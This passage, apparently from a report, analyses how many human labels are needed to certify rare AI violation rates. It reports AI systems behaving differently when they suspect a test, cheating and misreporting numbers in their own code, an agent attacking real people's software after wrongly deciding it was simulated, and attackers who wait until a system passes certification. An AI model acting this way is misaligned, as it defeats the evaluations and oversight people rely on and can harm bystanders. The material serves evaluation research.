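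For misbehavior such as fabricating facts, the judge also reads the model's written reasoning, because the category covers only statements that this reasoning indicates are untrue. If a later model stops writing down such doubts, its flag rate will fall even if it fabricates just as often. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

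### Using public conversations instead

Outside auditors can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations with each of five OpenAI models. By the rule of three, that is enough to find behaviors with rates as low as about 0.003%.

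The forecasts were rough but informative. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT data. Sheahan and Carroll, who included more models, found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For six categories related to agents' work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. One of the six was claiming that unfinished work is done, so WildChat would be a poor basis for a claim about refund notices.

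Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favor other OpenAI models. Using an older model, o3, as the judge gave almost the same ranking, but o3 is also from OpenAI and could have the same bias.

### Rare violations on online platforms

Social media companies use many human labels to measure rare violations. YouTube publishes a violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, which it estimates from a sample labeled by its reviewers. The first published figure, for the last quarter of 2020, was 0.16% to 0.18%. If this is an ordinary 95% interval from a simple random sample, producing it would take about 650,000 labels. Sampling more heavily where violations are likely would reduce that number.

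Meta calls the same quantity prevalence. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* puts bullying and harassment at 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook, and violent and graphic content at about 0.09%. For terrorist content, which is much rarer, Meta has previously given only an upper limit of 0.05%, because its samples contained too few violations for an estimate. By the rule of three, establishing a limit of 0.05% takes about 6,000 labels with no violations. Pinterest uses machine learning to choose which content to sample, and Dobi and colleagues describe its use of a language model to label that content.

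These platforms have an easier task than the refund assistant's developer. Most of their published rates are several times the refund target, and the rates describe past views, so the platforms don't have to assume that a test resembles later use. The rates still depend on the rule reviewers apply. YouTube warns that its rate may rise temporarily after it changes a policy, because some previously acceptable videos now count as violations.

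### Crashes that announce themselves

In driving, most serious failures can be detected without a human reviewer. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, uses the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would require only 3.9 million miles without one.

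Commercial fleets can cover such distances because they accumulate miles by carrying paying passengers, and nobody has to review each trip. Kusano and colleagues at the driverless taxi company Waymo (2025) compared the company's first 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less common (interval 87% to 99%).

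The same 56.7 million miles are far too few to support a claim about deaths. At the average US rate, the expected number of deaths over that distance is about 0.6, so a fleet no safer than average would have a 54% chance of recording no deaths. The comparison with human drivers also depends on complete crash records, but the US road safety agency estimates that police never hear of about a third of injury crashes.

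A false refund notice is much easier to overlook than a crash. Some customers will complain when the money does not arrive, but others will forget or blame their bank. A company that counts only complaints will underestimate the rate of false notices, and it can't tell by how much without reading conversations.

### Models that suspect a test

Results from a pre-release test apply to later use only if the model behaves the same way in both. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not establish that it behaved differently in testing than it would in later use.

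The effect on behavior can be positive or negative. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. When models do worse in a test than in real use, the test overstates the violation rate, so a certificate would be safe but harder to obtain.

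*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that found the more dangerous pattern in Claude Fable 5.2. Adding one line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut its rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single test environment. But if suspicion of being tested reduced false refund notices by the same factor of five, an assistant that just met the target of 1 in 10,000 in a test would break the rule in about 1 of 2,000 real conversations.

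The same experiment shows how a reader can miss violations. peralice skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating and at first took them for false alarms, because the model's explanations were convincing. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. A developer whose reviewers dismiss doubtful flags after a quick look would miss violations like these.

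Anthropic measures how often its models' suspicion that they are being tested affects their choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that a judge model with access to readings of Mythos 5.2's internal state linked suspicion to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. According to cheema, Anthropic says little about whether the suspicion made behavior better or worse, or by how much, and a developer would need to know both to correct a test result.

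Discarding the runs in which the model was suspicious would not solve the problem. If 43% of 30,000 clean labels came from such runs, the remaining 17,100 would support a limit of about 1 in 5,700, and that limit would apply only to the kinds of conversation that don't make the model suspicious.

Models can also mistake real situations for tests. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By the same logic, a reader who finds a false refund notice in a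 test should count it as a violation, even if the assistant believed the situation was simulated.

Replayed conversations avoid much of this difficulty, since GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. But replayed conversations come from past users, who may differ from later ones.

### Users who change

Zhao argues that reliability is a property of a model paired with a particular group of users. In one of his examples, from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions all resemble the first set would see errors about 9% of the time, and a user with an equal mix of both would see them about 27% of the time. In another study that Zhao cites, changing only the format of a prompt changed one Llama model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

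A certificate can allow for some change in users. Let D(x) be the probability of input x during the test and D′(x) its probability later. If no input becomes more than r times as likely, then

new violation rate = Σ D′(x) · v(x) ≤ r · Σ D(x) · v(x) = r · p.

Suppose long disputes make up 1% of conversations and cause all the false refund notices. If a billing outage raises their share to 5%, the violation rate rises fivefold. For the certificate to still hold after such a change, the developer has to certify a rate of 1 in 50,000 at the start, which takes about 150,000 clean labels. The formula also assumes that no new kinds of input appear. If the company adds a new payment method, r has no upper limit for conversations about it.

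The ChatGPT data give some idea of how much change to expect. When Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 conversation openings from GPT-5.2's users and then from its own, the flag rates differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. To allow for an increase that large, the refund developer would need about 75,000 clean labels. Rates also varied while a single model was in use, and in the median category they varied more over that time than from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain part of this.

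When nobody can justify exact frequencies, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible ones and monitoring lightly between full tests. He presents this as a research program and has not yet tested it as a whole.

### Adversaries who adapt

The bound for changing users fails against someone who deliberately causes violations after the test. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite test can rule out an attacker who leaves the system alone until it passes and then interferes. The proof assumes that the attacker can see when the system passes and still has access to it afterwards, and that until then the tester sees exactly what they would see without an attacker. It also assumes that nobody later inspects the system or withdraws the certificate.

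Suppose an unattacked system passes with probability at least 1 − γ and then completes H runs without inspection. If its violation rate is p normally and v under attack, the attacker causes on average at least

H · (v − p) · (1 − γ)

extra violations. For a flawless refund assistant that passes 95% of the time, an attacker who can raise the rate to 1 in 100 would cause at least 950 false notices in the next 100,000 conversations. A stricter test does not lower this number unless it also fails more good assistants. The certificate is still correct about the system during the test, but it no longer describes the system in use.

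Monitoring after release can limit the damage. Singh's monitor keeps a running score like the gambler's in the sequential tests, except that the bet is that the violation rate is above a reference level. It shuts the system down when the score gets too high. In simulated banking tasks, the monitor reduced violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker knew the rule and could see the score. Part of the reduction came from the agents doing less work, since they completed only about 12 tasks on average before the shutdown.

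The monitor needs a correct verdict on every run. A program supplied them in the banking simulation, but for the refund assistant, people would have to keep labeling conversations after release. With a reference rate of 1 in 10,000, a 5% chance of a false alarm and 100,000 planned conversations, the monitor would shut the assistant down if two false notices appeared in the first 200 conversations. If an attacker raised the rate to only 1 in 2,000, people would typically have to label about 28,000 conversations before the shutdown, nearly as many as the original certificate required.

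## The cost at which human labelling stops being feasible

Whether a company can afford 30,000 labels depends mainly on how long each judgment takes, what readers earn, and how often the company has to repeat the labelling for a new version.

### Reading time and pay

Two minutes is a realistic time to judge a short conversation. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people each judged the harmlessness of 100 items. They took 56 seconds per item on average, excluding idle pauses of more than 30 seconds. When they also explained their reasoning, the total was about six minutes per item. For *DialFork* (2026), volunteers took an estimated 2.5 minutes to annotate each conversation, all of which followed set workflows.

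Agent runs take much longer to review. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, asked professional data scientists to review runs by customer support agents and coding agents. Each customer support run took about 20 minutes, and each coding run about 30. The reviewers checked only errors that judge models had flagged, so a search for missed violations could take longer. But they also graded the judge's explanation of each error, so a plain yes or no about one rule might be quicker. At 20 minutes per conversation, the refund certificate would take 10,000 hours instead of 1,000.

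Pay varies widely too. Prolific advises companies that recruit online participants to offer at least $12 an hour, and its usual platform fee of 42.8% brings that to about $17 (*Get expert human feedback, fast*). People who read coding agents' logs for *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) earned $50 an hour. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor, which hires experts to grade AI output, gives its average rate as $86. The paid legal experts in *JudgmentBench* (2026) typically earned $100 to $150.

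The table shows what a clean sample costs at 95% confidence, with 2,000 working hours in a person-year.

| Target rate | Clean labels | Time at 2 minutes each | Cost at $17 an hour | Time at 30 minutes each | Cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 hours | $1,700 | 1,500 hours | $75,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 hours | $17,000 | 7.5 person-years | $750,000 |
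| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 5 person-years | $170,000 | 75 person-years | $7.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 50 person-years | $1.7 million | 750 person-years | $75 million |
| 1 in 365 million | 1.1 billion | 18,200 person-years | $620 million | 273,000 person-years | $27 billion |

For short conversations, time is a tighter limit than money. A large company could pay $1.7 million to certify a rate of 1 in a million, but 100 full-time readers would need six months, and by then the developer may have replaced the assistant. A developer that releases a new version every month and certifies each one from scratch needs six full-time readers for a target of 1 in 10,000 and 600 for a target of 1 in a million. For half-hour agent runs, even 1 in 10,000 takes 90 full-time readers.

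### The price of second readings

The table assumes one reading per rollout, but researchers who need reliable labels usually collect several. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had three people judge each run of an agent that operates a computer, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreements. The work took roughly 800 hours for the 1,019 runs they kept, or about 47 minutes per run.

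*MAADBench* (2026) compares the labeling costs of several other collections of agent runs. For one called TRAIL, the first reader spent 35 minutes on a run and four others then spent 20 minutes each checking the result, a total of 115 minutes. If people labeled 29,956 runs this way, a certificate for 1 in 10,000 would take 29 person-years. For another collection, Who&When, three experts spent 84.3 hours in total on 184 runs, which is 27.5 minutes per run for all three together. (*MAADBench* gives this as the time per annotator, but the division gives the total.)

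Rereading runs that already have a harmless label seldom changes the result. For *ATBench* (2026), five reviewers checked all 1,000 runs in a benchmark built largely by an automated pipeline. They changed four verdicts from unsafe to safe and one from safe to unsafe, although half of the runs were unsafe. In a refund sample with far fewer violations, rereading the harmless conversations would find even fewer missed violations, so the extra hours are better spent labelling new conversations.

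Careless readers can be a larger expense. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares people and language models at interpreting the word "they," had to discard the answers of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers. Because all 41 were still paid, the cost per 100 usable labels rose from $40.98 to $93.33. The same number of labels from carefully recruited local students cost $68.75. If the same share of answers had to be discarded, the $17,000 refund certificate would cost about $39,000.

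### Targets derived from use

If the assistant holds a million conversations a day, a certificate for 1 in 10,000 allows up to 100 false refund notices daily. To expect fewer than one a year, the company would have to certify a rate below 1 in 365 million, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, which takes 1.1 billion clean labels. Even at exactly that rate, there is a 63% chance of at least one false notice during the year.

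According to Fortune, Mercor says it pays experts about $2 million a day, which buys roughly 23,000 hours of work at its average rate. Together, these experts would need more than four years to read 1.1 billion conversations at two minutes each, and 64 years at half an hour each.

The same calculation works for any amount of use. If the assistant will hold N conversations while the certificate is valid, and the company accepts at most m expected violations, the target rate is m/N and the certificate takes about 3N/m clean labels. With m = 1, people must read about three times as many conversations as the certificate covers. Having a person check every conversation before the customer sees the replies would take a third as much reading. Certification takes less reading than checking everything only if the company accepts more than about three expected violations, regardless of the company's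 size.

Regulators in other industries set limits in the same range. Under US aviation guidance, a catastrophic failure condition should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and a hazardous one less than once in 10 million. The strictest level of IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, limits failures to fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands for protection systems that rarely have to act. The software for the Sizewell B reactor originally had the same target. Drug regulators accept an added lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 100,000 from certain impurities.

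These numbers are in different units, and a flight hour is not comparable to a conversation. The limits for drug impurities come from extrapolating animal studies at much higher doses, and aviation regulators judge software mainly by how rigorously its developers built and checked it, so the numbers don't mean that anyone has demonstrated such rates by counting failures.

### Why testing cannot reach the aviation target

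Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated what it would take to demonstrate the aviation target by testing. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. In *life testing*, engineers run copies of the system under real conditions and record when they fail. The expected time to the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

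One failure is also too little evidence. If engineers stop at the first failure and allow a 5% chance of rejecting a good system, they have a more than 50% chance of accepting a system that fails ten times as often. Waiting for three failures lowers the chance of accepting the worse system to about 1%, but it takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

*Reliability growth models* seem to avoid this problem. Developers test a program until it fails, repair the fault and test again. They then fit a curve to the falling failure rates and use it to predict the rate after the last repair. Butler and Finelli applied this method to an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth, and the fitted line fell by a factor of about four with each repair.

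If the program handles ten inputs a second, the aviation target allows a failure rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the fitted line, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that rate. The last of these would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years of testing at normal speed. Across the six programs, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Using the curve reduces the testing needed after the last repair, but developers still have to wait for the rare failures that reveal the last faults.

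At less extreme rates, a growth model could save many labels. Suppose each repair cuts the refund assistant's violation rate to a quarter of what it was. To reach 1 in a million, the developer has to find and repair one more violation when the rate is about 4 in a million. Finding it takes 250,000 conversations on average, far fewer than the three million clean labels in the table. But the final rate is an extrapolation that assumes the last repair worked as well as the earlier ones and caused no new violations, and nobody has tested the repaired assistant enough to confirm this.

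Butler and Finelli found one favorable case, a system that receives inputs rarely but is quick to test. Such a system has few chances to fail during a ten-hour flight, so a higher risk of failure per input is acceptable. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure is 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, 1.3 years for one input a day and 16 days for one input a month. They warn that these times are optimistic, because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one.

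They add that someone also has to decide whether each output is correct, which often makes a test slower than normal operation. When people do the judging, this delay removes the advantage of slow systems. The 16 days correspond to about 14 million tests, which would take a person 230 years of work to judge at two minutes per output.

### The evidential ceiling

AI safety benchmarks usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates which claims benchmarks of this size can support. The *evidential ceiling* of an evaluation is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds of elevated risk versus acceptable risk on a fixed testing budget.

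For a benchmark, the elevated hypothesis is a harm rate of p and the acceptable one is a lower rate r · p, with r = 1/2 in Kaur's main examples. If n independent trials show no harm, the odds of elevated risk change by the likelihood ratio

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − r · p)]^n, which is about e^(−n · p · (1 − r)).

A ratio near 1 means that the result is hardly any evidence. For 520 clean prompts and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, Λ is 0.77, so even odds become 0.77 to 1. To push the ratio down to a chosen standard τ with at most N trials, the elevated rate must be at least about

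p_min = ln(1/τ) / (N · (1 − r)).

With N = 100,000 and τ = 1/2, this boundary is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, even 100,000 trials without a violation will not halve the odds of elevated risk.

Halving the odds is a weak standard, because someone who starts with even odds would still give the higher rate a probability of one third. Kaur suggests choosing τ according to how bad each mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the starting odds are even, τ should be 1/100. Human labelling then becomes infeasible even for much more common harms.

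| What 100,000 clean trials must achieve | Lowest harm rate at which they can |
|---|---|
| Halve the odds of p compared with p/2 | 1 in 72,000 |
| Certify a rate below p at 95% confidence | 1 in 33,000 |
| Reduce the odds of p compared with p/2 tenfold | 1 in 22,000 |
| Reduce the odds of p compared with p/2 a hundredfold | 1 in 11,000 |

The budget of 100,000 trials is also a choice. Reading that many two-minute conversations takes 3,300 hours. In the same time, people can read only about 6,700 half-hour agent runs, which would certify a rate of 1 in 2,200. The rate at which labeling stops being feasible therefore depends on the standard, the budget and the reading time. Kaur claims no new mathematics and traces the bound to the rule of three. Developers can use the formula to work out before a test what a clean result would allow them to claim.

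### What current benchmarks can support

Modest benchmarks are enough for common harms. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that a model has that rate, and 458 reduce them tenfold. Requiring 299 clean prompts keeps the chance of wrongly passing a model at that rate below 5%. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for all three.

Kaur also finds that at this rate a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. Both results are evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 should fail about five times in 520 prompts. The ratio is therefore a weaker defense of benchmarks than it may seem.

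Kaur's audit covers eight evaluation suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven have the 299 items needed to certify a rate of 1 in 100, but none has the 2,995 needed for 1 in 1,000. A model that causes harm once in 1,000 prompts would complete AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time, and one that does so once in 10,000 would do so 95% of the time. An AdvBench result with no failures supports an upper limit of only 1 in 174 on the rate of harm.

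Comparing two models is even harder. Developers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a harm rate of 1 in 100. The eight suites would have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting that change, depending on the suite.

The audit is a calculation from the size of each suite, not a measurement of any model. Kaur assumes the same harm rates for all eight suites, although they measure different things. For example, XSTest measures how often models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

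Benchmarks can probably certify less than the audit suggests, because many of their prompts are variations on the same few templates. If each template produced 25 prompts and results within a template had a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would give about as much information as 150 independent ones, too few to certify even 1 in 100. Kaur also compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user messages, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The limit of 1 in 174 therefore applies to prompts like those in AdvBench, not to ordinary use.

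### More discriminating tests

A skilled tester who adapts to the model's answers may learn more per hour than a fixed list of prompts would show. Let q₁ be the chance that one complete testing campaign finds a violation in a model with elevated risk, and q₀ the chance that it finds one in an acceptable model. A campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

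With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failed campaign reduces the odds ninefold, the same reduction as 4,400 clean prompts give when the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000. If the tester can also break 85% of acceptable models, the odds fall only by a third, so a high success rate on bad models is not enough. Kaur invented these values to illustrate the formula. A campaign counts as one trial even if it contains 100 prompts, because each prompt depends on the earlier answers.

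Certifying the refund assistant would take far fewer human judgments if each test campaign had at least a 90% chance of exposing any assistant above the target. Two campaigns that found no violation would then be enough, because an assistant above the target would pass both at most 1% of the time. But some assistants above the target have no weakness for a tester to find. For example, one that adds a false notice at random to slightly more than 1 in 10,000 conversations would pass a campaign of 100 conversations 99% of the time.

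Kaur recommends measuring q₁ on a reference model known to have the fault. The result will be too high if the reference model's fault is easier to trigger, or if the model under test recognizes the campaign and behaves better. As with a judge model's sensitivity, the developer would need a representative sample of hidden faults to rule this out.

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs. APIsec sells security testing, so it could benefit from the conclusion that skilled testing is worth more than larger benchmarks. The formula is correct and easy to check, but its usefulness depends on values of q₁ and q₀ that nobody has measured for rare violations.

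### What a developer can do at the boundary

Butler and Finelli saw only two choices for life-critical software: accept a weaker requirement or stop trying to demonstrate reliability by experiment. They wrote that "neither option is very appealing." The refund assistant's developer has a few more options, but would have to give something up with each.

Weakening the target from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 reduces the reading from 50 person-years to half a person-year. With a million conversations a day, the certificate allows 100 false notices daily instead of one. The weaker target can be reasonable if the company limits the damage, for example by paying every refund that the assistant wrongly announces.

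A narrower claim saves labels only if it changes what people have to check. Certifying the assistant for one group of customers takes as many labels as certifying it for everyone, because 3/ε applies to any distribution of inputs. But the company can limit how much customers use the assistant. During a trial release of 30,000 conversations, an assistant certified for 1 in 10,000 would send at most three false notices on average, though the company gives up wider use until it has a stronger certificate. Alternatively, the company can restrict the claim to violations that software can recognize, such as a standard refund notice without a matching payment record. A computer can then check millions of conversations, but the claim no longer covers false notices in the assistant's own words.

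The developer can also assume that a judge model catches at least 90% of violations. If the judge flags 1% of conversations, certifying a rate of 1 in a million takes about 33,000 clean labels on flagged conversations, or 1,100 hours of labelling instead of 100,000. The certificate then holds only if the judge does catch at least 90% of the assistant's own violations, which can't be checked by labelling only flagged conversations.

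Mathematical proof can replace some of the labels. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines proofs about ordinary programs with random testing. If a proof rules out failures on all inputs except a share w, testers need to sample only the remaining inputs, and 3w/ε runs without a failure are enough, where ε is the target failure rate. For a target of one in a billion, this reduces the number of runs from three billion to three million when w is 1 in 1,000, and to 3,000 when w is 1 in a million.

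Suppose the refund assistant can write freely in only 1 of 100 conversations and must choose from fixed replies in the rest. Suppose also that a proof shows the software never sends the refund reply without a matching payment. Certifying a rate of 1 in a million then takes 30,000 clean labels on the free-form conversations, the same 1,000 hours as the original certificate for 1 in 10,000. But the company gives up the assistant's ability to answer most customers in its own words, and it has to know exactly how common the free-form conversations are. The method's published tests covered small programs that work with whole numbers, and nobody has such a proof for open-ended text from a language model.

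Other evidence includes studies of a model's internal workings and the judgment of experts. Kaur leaves open how much either can change the odds, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could justify very strong claims about complex software. A developer who relies on it can argue that a model is safe but cannot certify it, because the probability of error is no longer known.
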